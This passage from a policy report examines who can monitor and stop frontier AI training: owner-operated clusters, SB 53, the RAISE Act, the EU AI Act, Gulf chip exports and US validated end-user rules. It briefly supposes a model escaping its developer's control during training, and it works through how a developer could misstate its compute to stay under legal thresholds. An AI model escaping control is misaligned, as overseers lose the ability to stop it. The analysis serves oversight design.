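When SpaceXAI trains a Grok model on SpaceX's own chips, no outside company keeps records of the job or can stop it. The same is true when a drug company uses a private cluster or a national laboratory uses its own supercomputer. Most of these owner-operators have far too few chips to train a leading model. The exceptions are mainly AI developers, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that regulate such developers directly.

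### AI developers with their own clusters

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. Its Colossus 1 site in Memphis opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and had 200,000 by February 2025. Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 newer chips in October 2025 and added another 110,000 by April 2026. By mid-2026 the two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly eight times what xAI had owned at the end of 2024. Even xAI used an outside provider for some of its work, training Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle.

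In May 2026 SpaceX began renting its chips to competitors. According to the company's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both sites, while SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a similar contract with Google for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month from October. The start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month.

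Renting out chips now brings in much of the revenue of SpaceX's AI division. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* attributes most of the division's second-quarter growth to chip rental contracts. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the division's revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. That figure includes revenue from Grok and the social network X, but Anthropic's fee alone would come to $3.75 billion, about half the total.

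SpaceX still has plenty of compute for its own models. The two sites held about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in late November. Colossus 1 accounts for 280,000 of them, and Google's chips for about the same number. robonomics estimates that Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is around 95,000 chips, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents. At Google's price, Reflection's fee would pay for about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting all four leaves roughly 900,000 for SpaceXAI.

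A site can be less capable than its chip count suggests. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays on the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centers. Such a site may suit many medium-sized jobs better than a single enormous job.

Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, and the same will apply to Google's contract from January 2027. If SpaceX took all these chips back for Grok, about 800,000 H100-equivalents would, within a few months, no longer have a provider separate from the developer using them.

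The other large developers that supply their own compute are Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, both part of hyperscalers. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s in 2024 and had built a cluster of 100,000 by the end of that year. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train a model it never released.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic still rented almost all their compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reports earlier in the year said Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs, but its share prospectus describes a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, may lend Anthropic about a third of the money. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports the lease and the loan, citing Reuters.

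Anthropic has a provider under this lease only if another company runs the chips. If Anthropic runs them itself, the company that holds title could do little except take them back after a default.

Anthropic's other deals are similarly mixed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports a deal that would supply about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, if AMD's chips were as power-efficient as Nvidia's Blackwell. Buying "capacity" can mean owning the chips or renting them. 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $250 million of chips from Fractile, a British start-up. Anthropic will presumably own those chips, but the order is small compared with the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

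Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that $8.9 billion went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. So the work that matters most to a regulator of frontier training still runs mostly on other companies' machines.

OpenAI may change its position sooner if it runs the TPUs it plans to buy. It has also developed a chip with Broadcom for running finished models.

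### Other companies and research laboratories

Some companies buy their own chips to keep control of their systems or protect private data. Epoch AI has no total for them or for scientific institutions, but announcements by individual owners give some idea of the range. The last column below assumes each owner runs a single job on all its chips at 40% utilisation.

| Owner | Cluster | H100-equivalents | As of | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
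|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, the part not rented out | About 900,000 | November 2026 | 3 days |
| Meta | H100 cluster | 100,000 | Late 2024 | 29 days |
| Tesla | Cortex, Texas | 67,000 | Mid-2025 | 43 days |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | El Capitan, California | 44,000 | Late 2024 | 65 days |
| Jülich research centre | JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | September 2025 | 120 days |
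| Eli Lilly | Drug-discovery cluster | 2,500 | Early 2026 | 3 years |

Tesla and Livermore have enough chips to perform 10^26 operations within 90 days, though neither is among the 13 large sites outside the hyperscalers in Epoch AI's data. Tesla built its Cortex cluster to train driving software. To train a leading general-purpose model, Tesla would need different data and expertise, which it might find more easily than most carmakers because Elon Musk also runs SpaceX. Eli Lilly's cluster is probably more typical of large enterprises. It could train useful protein models, but its chips would be obsolete by the time it finished a run of 10^26 operations.

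The US government owns El Capitan and uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so American officials don't need a cloud company to tell them what it is running. The Jülich centre divides JUPITER's time among many scientific projects. It knows who the outside scientists are, counts their hours and can close their accounts, as a provider would, so only the work of its own staff lacks an outside check.

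Research laboratories train language models, but with far less compute than frontier developers use. In 2025, Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model, on about 4,000 chips at their national supercomputing centre. The run took between 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of 10^26.

Some banks, defence agencies and other cautious owners disconnect their machines from the Internet. Even the seller then cannot see what the machines are doing, and a check that required each chip to contact its maker would also fail. These installations mostly run models that are already trained, which takes only a few servers. They therefore matter little to a regulator concerned with frontier training, though they would matter to one who wanted to control the use of a dangerous model that anyone could download.

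### Laws that bind the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act put duties on the developer, whoever owns the chips.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties |
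| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Companies that put such a model on the EU market |
| Main safety duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Test the model, reduce serious risks and keep it secure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
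| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including models they haven't released. The EU's act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, so a company that kept a powerful model only for its own use might avoid it.

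The American threshold now misses many leading models. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so they did not individually trigger SB 53's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic is still covered as long as it has trained one model above the threshold, but a newcomer that matched those Claude models with half the compute would not be covered at all. Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would not have to publish a safety plan, even if it trained a model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover both companies if they sold their models in Europe.

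#### How a regulator would learn of a breach

All three laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. Neither American law requires developers to tell the state before starting a large training run or to get an independent audit. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. It must also document how much compute the training took, which it calculates itself.

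Employees are the most likely source of contrary evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks and report them, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Commission accepts anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act. It can also demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. A regulator could therefore find out a good deal, but only once it had a reason to investigate.

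Investors' right to accurate information also helps outsiders estimate a company's compute. Epoch AI has relatively firm estimates for Colossus because SpaceX, now a listed company, has made specific statements about its chips and power. But not all listed companies give this much detail. Google, for example, doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

### The same training run on rented and owned chips

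Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model on 40,000 H100s in Texas for 90 days, at 40% utilisation, and plans to sell the model in Europe. The run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for all three laws to apply once New York's is in force. In one version the company rents the chips from a neocloud, and in the other it owns them and runs them in its own building.

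| | Rented chips | Owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the run | The developer; the neocloud knows the customer, the number of chips and the hours | The developer |
| Who holds indirect evidence | The neocloud's chip supplier and power company | The developer's chip supplier and power company |
| Who must report it under current law | The developer, to the European Commission | The developer, to the European Commission |
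| Who would also report it if providers had to | The neocloud | Nobody |
| Who could stop it within minutes | The developer or the neocloud | The developer |
| Whom a court could order to stop | The developer or the neocloud | The developer |

Although current law doesn't require the neocloud to report the run, its records would be valuable in an investigation. Suppose the developer falsely claimed that it had used 10,000 chips. Even at full speed, 10,000 H100s would have performed only about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is safely below the American threshold. Investigators could immediately disprove the claim with the neocloud's invoices. If the developer owned the chips, they would have to reconstruct the number from sales records and electricity bills. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts of computing equipment per H100, the actual cluster would draw around 58 megawatts,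 compared with 15 for a cluster of 10,000. The power company would have a record of this but no reason to think it mattered, and the site would be smaller than those Epoch AI usually tracks.

A lie about how fast the chips ran would be harder to catch in either version. If the developer admitted to using 40,000 chips but claimed that they had averaged 29% of their peak speed, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25, again below the threshold. The neocloud could not disprove this from chip counts and hours alone, and on a bare-metal rental it might have no more detailed data.

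The neocloud's ability to cut off the developer would matter most in an emergency, for example if the developer lost control of the model during training and would not shut it down. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine after a violation, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $216 million, so a $1 million fine would add less than half a percent. The EU could fine the company $60 million, or 3% of its revenue, and keep the model off its market, but it could not stop the training in Texas.

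### What direct regulation can replace

When a developer moves from rented to owned chips, the regulator loses an independent cloud provider that could report on the developer's use of the chips and cut off its access. The regulator can still identify, question and fine the developer, and take it to court. Those powers give it considerable leverage over SpaceX, Meta or Google, which have known addresses, enormous assets in the United States and thousands of employees who could report a breach.

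A legislature could also replace much of what the regulator loses. It could require independent auditors to compare a developer's job logs with its chip purchases and electricity use, which would catch the claim about 10,000 chips. It could also station inspectors at the largest clusters and give them authority to order a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it regulates the plants' owners even though most plants have no outside provider either.

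A company that runs its own chips has no cloud provider to oversee it, but a regulator can still sue the company if it is within the regulator's jurisdiction. This weakens the argument for on-chip controls where that argument relies on American owner-operators. Direct regulation helps much less with a developer that owns chips in a country whose government won't cooperate. California cannot inspect a cluster in China, and the EU's fines matter only to a company that wants to sell in Europe or has assets there.

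## Government-backed and Gulf projects

Governments that want AI compute in their own countries mostly leave it to companies to buy and run. Epoch AI estimates that these "sovereign AI" projects made up 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, which would be about $29 billion of equipment.

Few government-backed and Gulf projects consist of state-owned machines under one government's control. The chips fall under American export law, and the biggest users in the Gulf will probably be American.

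The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body, owns Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, so European officials can find out who is using it without asking a cloud company.

South Korea's programme is more typical. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with about 260,000 chips. Cloud companies such as Naver and Kakao would host around 50,000 of them for a government programme. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver were to get the other 210,000 for their own businesses. Most of this "sovereign" compute would therefore belong to ordinary companies, which Korean regulators can inspect and fine.

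### The Emirati campus

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents launched a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, the company leading the project. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

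The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. At its launch, the partners said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Its intended users include OpenAI as well as Emirati government agencies and businesses. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected that year.

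Epoch AI's projection of 250,000 H100-equivalents for the site presumably covers those first 200 megawatts. At the same density, the full 5 gigawatts would power over 6 million, slightly more than all the compute outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or equivalent chips, to G42. A GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 with a general-purpose processor. The 35,000 chips would equal about 88,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 33 days. Judging by CoreWeave's site in Dalton, they would draw only about 77 megawatts, so G42 and its partners needed permission for many more chips to fill even the first 200 megawatts.

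That permission came on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a list of buyers that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The list includes:

- the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned corporations or contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud business
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

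The rule doesn't limit how many chips they can buy. No neocloud is on the list, though any company can apply and should get a decision within 30 days. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, they must apply to stay on the list.

G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). An American majority owner would be easier for US regulators to penalise, although the data centers would stay in the UAE.

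The war with Iran may change where those data centers are built. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. The Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Straits Times, 2026) describes plans to spread the later phases across the country and put some facilities underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Several scattered or underground sites would be harder to inspect than one campus.

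### Microsoft's own data centers in the UAE

Microsoft built its capacity in the UAE under individual export licences. In November 2025, the company said it had accumulated chips there equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia model. It had recently obtained licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which it planned to use for GB300s. Together these come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than a cluster needs to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

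Microsoft and OpenAI used to wait months for such licences, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Since July, neither has needed one for its own operations in the UAE. Licence totals therefore no longer cap Microsoft's compute there, and outsiders can no longer use them to estimate it.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

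Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco holds 49% of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In early 2026, all the data centers in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts for all types of computing.

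In November 2025, Humain received the same American approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. It also announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Fortune (2025) reported a deal to build a 500-megawatt data center for xAI and another to put 150,000 chips in an Amazon "AI Zone" in Riyadh.

Humain has built far less than it has announced. In August 2025, its chief executive said that sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each of up to 100 megawatts, would open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). In October 2026, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), though this may be a different site. However, AMD (2026) announced in August that Humain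 had a cluster of MI355X chips serving customers inside and outside the kingdom. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes a working cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips as a small fraction of what Humain has promised.

Humain's next steps are also modest. In October it announced an 84-megawatt expansion with about 27,000 Nvidia chips. The first phase has about 6,000 B300s, 1% of the 600,000 chips in the earlier plan. They are equivalent to 15,000 H100s, about half of what a frontier-capable cluster needs at the 10^26 threshold. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), deployment of the B300s starts in the last quarter of 2026, and the other 21,000 or so chips follow in mid-2027. Most of the later chips, 50 megawatts' worth, are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands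 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually supply a gigawatt. With that much power, Humain could grow quickly if it can get the chips and customers.

The table summarises the four main projects.

| Project | Chips approved | Progress by late 2026 | Owner | Operator | Intended users |
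|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no limit since July 2026 | First 200 MW expected in 2026 | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, Emirati agencies and companies |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 81,900 A100-equivalents under licence; no limit since July 2026 | At least 21,500 A100-equivalents | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers |
| Humain's cloud | 35,000 GB300s | AMD and Nvidia clusters running, sizes not published | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries, companies and foreign customers |
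| Amazon's zone in Riyadh | No separate approval published | Up to 150,000 chips planned | Not published | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers |

Public statements don't show how many of the 35,000 chips G42 or Humain has received. In January 2026, G42 was still waiting for its first delivery.

### The published conditions

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. A reader can't tell whether the companies must report every cloud customer, only the largest ones, or just the location of the chips.

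The July rule adds no published security standard or reporting schedule for G42's licence-free chips. Stricter terms may exist in the framework the two governments signed in May 2025 or in private agreements with the companies. But because G42 no longer needs a licence, Commerce can't attach new conditions to each sale as it did before.

The commitments on China are somewhat clearer. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Before its deal with Microsoft, G42 reportedly promised the US government to stop working with Chinese companies altogether. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in the UAE still requires a licence, according to Mondaq.

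G42's approval also leaves in place the separate licence requirements that depend on who uses the chips and for what. The November 2026 rule on providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies is a restriction of this kind, so it probably applies to G42 too. The rule did not yet exist when the UAE gained its new status in July.

### American operators and local buyers

An American company can keep control of its chips in the Gulf, or a local company can buy chips and run them itself. Saudi Gazette reports that Amazon will deploy and manage the chips in its Riyadh zone, which is an example of the first structure. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes Nvidia GB300s and Amazon Trainium chips there, connected to Amazon's cloud services. Humain buys and runs the chips in its own cloud.

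| | American company runs the chips | Local company buys and runs the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can identify a customer and cut it off | The American company, probably from abroad if necessary | The local company |
| How Washington can punish a failure to act | Fines, court orders, prosecution of staff | Refusing more chips, blacklisting the company |
| What happens to installed chips if Washington withdraws its approval | Washington can order the company to shut them down | They can keep running |
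| What the host government can do | Apply local law, control the site | The same, often with influence as an owner |
| Whose work has no independent check | The operator's own | The operator's own and often the host government's |

American regulators can clearly oversee the chips that Amazon or Microsoft runs for customers through those companies. Humain, like Amazon and Microsoft, can cut off its customers, but the US government has less direct power over Humain. The government's main threat is to refuse further chip sales, which matters to Humain because it has received only a small share of the chips it wants.

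Humain is also less independent of some of its customers, because the Saudi state controls both. For example, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce runs work on Humain's Nvidia cluster, and that work has no outside provider under the definition used for companies. This matters little for a ministry's routine services, but it would matter if a Saudi intelligence agency wanted to train a model on the same machines. Amazon could refuse such a customer, although it would then have to deal with the Saudi government, which has authority over its data center.

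Host governments have power over American operators too. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can more easily impose rules on data centers in its territory than on those abroad. They surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. These companies had three groups of data centers in the UAE, none of which offered the advanced Nvidia chips covered by the survey. They had two groups in Saudi Arabia, one of which offered such chips, but only a model from 2017. As American companies move more compute to the Gulf, its governments gain power over AI developers that they did not have three years ago.

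Some projects combine the two structures. At Stargate UAE, G42 owns the site, but Oracle could cut off OpenAI, and American courts could order Oracle to do so. The arrangement between Humain and the Dutch neocloud Nebius, announced in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), is less clear. If Nebius brings its own chips to Neom, Humain is only a landlord. If Nebius rents chips from Humain and resells access to them, Humain may not know who the final user is.

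### How much control Washington gets

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that selling American chips gives Washington more influence than it would have if Gulf states bought chips elsewhere, and that the deals help the United States stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the country with the most compute will lead in AI, and that the United States needs overseas partners to expand its total compute. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also defends the July rule on security grounds.

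The UAE's concessions are good evidence that Washington had bargaining power before the chips arrived. The UAE cut AI ties with China and agreed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. It has since reaffirmed that investment commitment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told Hancock that G42 and Humain are seeking outside investors partly to keep their access to American chips.

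What the Gulf states would have done without American chips is less certain. Huawei tried to sell its own chips to the UAE, but Chinese customers hold nearly all of its output so far, and it might have struggled to supply a campus of this size. The UAE might have ended up with much less compute, rather than the same amount running on Chinese chips.

Critics worry that the deals could still help China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports a concern that G42 could rent its capacity to Beijing. The UAE is also the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

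Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about its security risks. The rule also provides for favourable treatment of chip licences involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. The official reasons for the rule are the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent the misuse of American technology. The financial tie gives critics a reason to doubt that this administration would enforce the terms strictly, though it doesn't show that the rule was a favour.

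The complaint about secrecy is well founded. Even the Middle East Institute, which favours the exports, raises the idea of publicising the requirements on G42 and Humain.

There is less evidence on inspections. The Bureau says it keeps an export control officer presence in the UAE and works closely with Emirati authorities to stop diversion. An officer who visits a data center can check that the chips are still there, but would need the operator's customer records to find out who is using them remotely. The published terms don't specify whether the US government can demand those records from G42. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are weak or simply confidential.

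Washington's ability to enforce the terms after delivery depends on how many more chips the buyer wants. Humain still needs licences and has approval for only a fraction of its planned purchases, so it has a strong reason to comply. G42 has more freedom until April 2027, but its first phase alone calls for five times the capacity due in 2026, so refusing it more chips would be a serious penalty. If the first 200 megawatts were already running, however, G42 would still have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times as many as a developer needs to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days.

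## Approving data centers in advance: validated end-user authorizations

The terms on which G42 receives American chips are mostly private. But in October 2024, before the large Gulf approvals, the Commerce Department created a public procedure for approving foreign data centers. A data center could apply to become a validated end user (VEU), a buyer that the US government has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The department already ran a similar scheme for companies in China and India, whose members included chipmakers, their suppliers and a Boeing plant that makes aircraft parts.

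The scheme lets officials question whoever owns and runs the chips, even if the owner uses them all itself, so in principle it could cover data centers that have no outside cloud provider.

### What the 2024 scheme required

Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), either a data center or a company that wanted to supply it could apply for authorization. The data center had to be in a country where American rules required a licence for advanced AI chips, but not in China or another arms-embargoed country.

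Applicants had to describe their ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, their ties to governments and armed forces, and the goods they wanted. Data centers also had to disclose:

- their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented them from doing so
- any business with organisations on US blacklists
- physical security, and which employees could reach the machines
- plans for cybersecurity, monitoring, staff vetting and incident reporting
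- how much compute each intended use would need
- how they would keep prohibited suppliers and technology out.

A cloud company also had to explain how it managed its tenants' identities and access. This comes close to a know-your-customer duty, although the company designed the checks itself and the government judged whether they were good enough.

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application. They considered the applicant's record on export controls, its foreign business relationships and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power. The host government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology.

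A successful applicant would receive a letter listing the goods it could import and the conditions it had to meet. The rule's examples of possible conditions include admitting American inspectors, keeping out anyone working for a blacklisted company, and not supplying compute above "prohibited thresholds" to countries of concern. The rule doesn't specify those thresholds.

Approval would have saved a lot of paperwork. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that suppliers could ship under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences. The authorisation covered nearly all the licensed equipment a data center needs, apart from military goods and a few other categories. The owner could use the equipment only at approved sites and could not pass it on to another company in the same country.

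In return, the data center had to report to the Commerce Department twice a year. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of the regulation as of November 2024, required the reports to list the chips received and their arrival dates, explain how the data center was using its compute, and list its customers with a description of each one's use. Suppliers had to send the data center a written list of the goods in their shipments. Both sides had to keep these lists and show them to officials on request.

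Officials could therefore compare suppliers' shipments with the data center's reported inventory. In the earlier example, a developer used 40,000 chips for a training run and claimed to have used 10,000. If its data center had been approved, the inventory would have shown the other 30,000 chips, and the developer would have had to explain how it was using them. A false claim that all 40,000 chips had run slowly would be harder to disprove, because the information about their speed would still come from the developer.

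The reports would also arrive late. They were due on 15 July and 15 January, each covering the previous half-year. A 90-day training run that started on 1 January would finish at the end of March but might not appear in a report until three and a half months later. The data center did have to promptly report any material change to its application, which might give earlier warning of a large new customer, but it would have much less reason to report a new project by a customer already on its list.

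### Universal and national status

Three months later, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide but exempted many sales to 18 allies and partners. Arms-embargoed countries remained largely cut off. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in neither group, where buyers would face limits on how much compute they could import.

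The rule also split the data-center scheme into two statuses. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies were eligible for universal status, which let them build data centers around the world under a single authorization. Companies from most other countries were eligible for national status, which covered one country at a time.

| | October 2024 scheme | Universal status | National status |
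|---|---|---|---|
| Who could qualify | Data centers in countries where chips needed a licence, except arms-embargoed ones | Companies headquartered in the US or an allied country | Companies headquartered outside arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Where the chips could go | Approved sites | At least 75% of the company's AI compute in the US and allied countries; at most 7% in any other country | Approved sites in the approved country |
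| Extra limit for American companies | None | At least half of their AI compute in the US | None |
| Limit on volume | No general limit | No fixed limit | About 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years |
| Customer list required in the application | Yes | No | Yes |

These limits would have kept most of the world's compute in the United States and allied countries but still allowed frontier-capable clusters elsewhere. With universal status, CoreWeave could have put 7% of its 852,000 H100-equivalents, about 60,000, in one country outside the allied group. That is nearly twice the 32,000 needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The limit for a company with national status was 320,000, enough to perform 10^27 operations in the same period.

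A buyer with neither status could apply for an ordinary licence, but it would have had to share a national quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. Small orders had a separate exception. A large company outside the allied countries therefore had a strong reason to seek approval.

After the rule change, only applicants for national status still had to provide a customer list, according to CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of the application requirements, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. Exempting applicants for universal status makes some sense for Microsoft or Amazon, since American officials have other ways to get their records. But a small neocloud from an allied country could also have applied for universal status without naming its customers.

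Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. One suggested method was to measure how quickly a machine replied to a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds would mean the machine was within 200 kilometres of the server. This could help catch smugglers, but it would not show who was using the chips or for what.

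### Non-enforcement and rescission

Most companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but compliance was to become mandatory only on 15 May, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Some security duties for approved data centers were to start in January 2026. Two days before the May deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

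Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a new rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March.

Meanwhile, the old text stayed in the regulations, which the law firm Pillsbury says left companies to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The pause didn't affect the older licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies, as the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 guidance described by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

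The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that created the new control on remote use. The Bureau says there that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the rule that remain, neither of which concerns the approval of data centers. One is an exception for chips sent abroad as part of manufacturing, and the other is the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

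Universal and national status are therefore gone, but whether the October 2024 scheme survives is less clear. It predates the Diffusion Rule, so undoing only that rule's changes would restore it. Gayed, who writes for investors, says the Bureau removed the whole data-center framework from the regulation, but elsewhere in the article he describes the change as removing its caps. A data-center owner would need to check the amended regulation before relying on the scheme.

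It may not matter much, because the government now has simpler ways to approve buyers in advance. In the UAE, it names companies that can receive advanced chips without a licence. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the November rule introduced a licence requirement but exempted chips going to companies headquartered in the United States. Exporters must file reports to use this exemption, and Gayed says the first monthly reports were due on 1 December. An exporter can count the chips it has shipped but usually doesn't know who will rent them. The 2024 scheme would have given officials information about who rents the chips.

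#### Whether any data center was approved

No data center appears to have received VEU status. Under the regulation, only companies on a published list qualify, and the list printed with the October 2024 rule contained only companies from the older scheme. The Commerce Department expected just ten applications for the new scheme.

The scheme seems to have been used little or not at all, since Microsoft, G42 and Humain all got approval for their Gulf chips by other routes. Most companies had little time to use the 2024 scheme before its future became uncertain. The Diffusion Rule replaced its terms after about three months, and the government stopped enforcing that rule four months after that. A company would have had to prepare a long application and persuade its government to give assurances without knowing whether the approval would still be useful a year later.

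### Chip factories that lost their status

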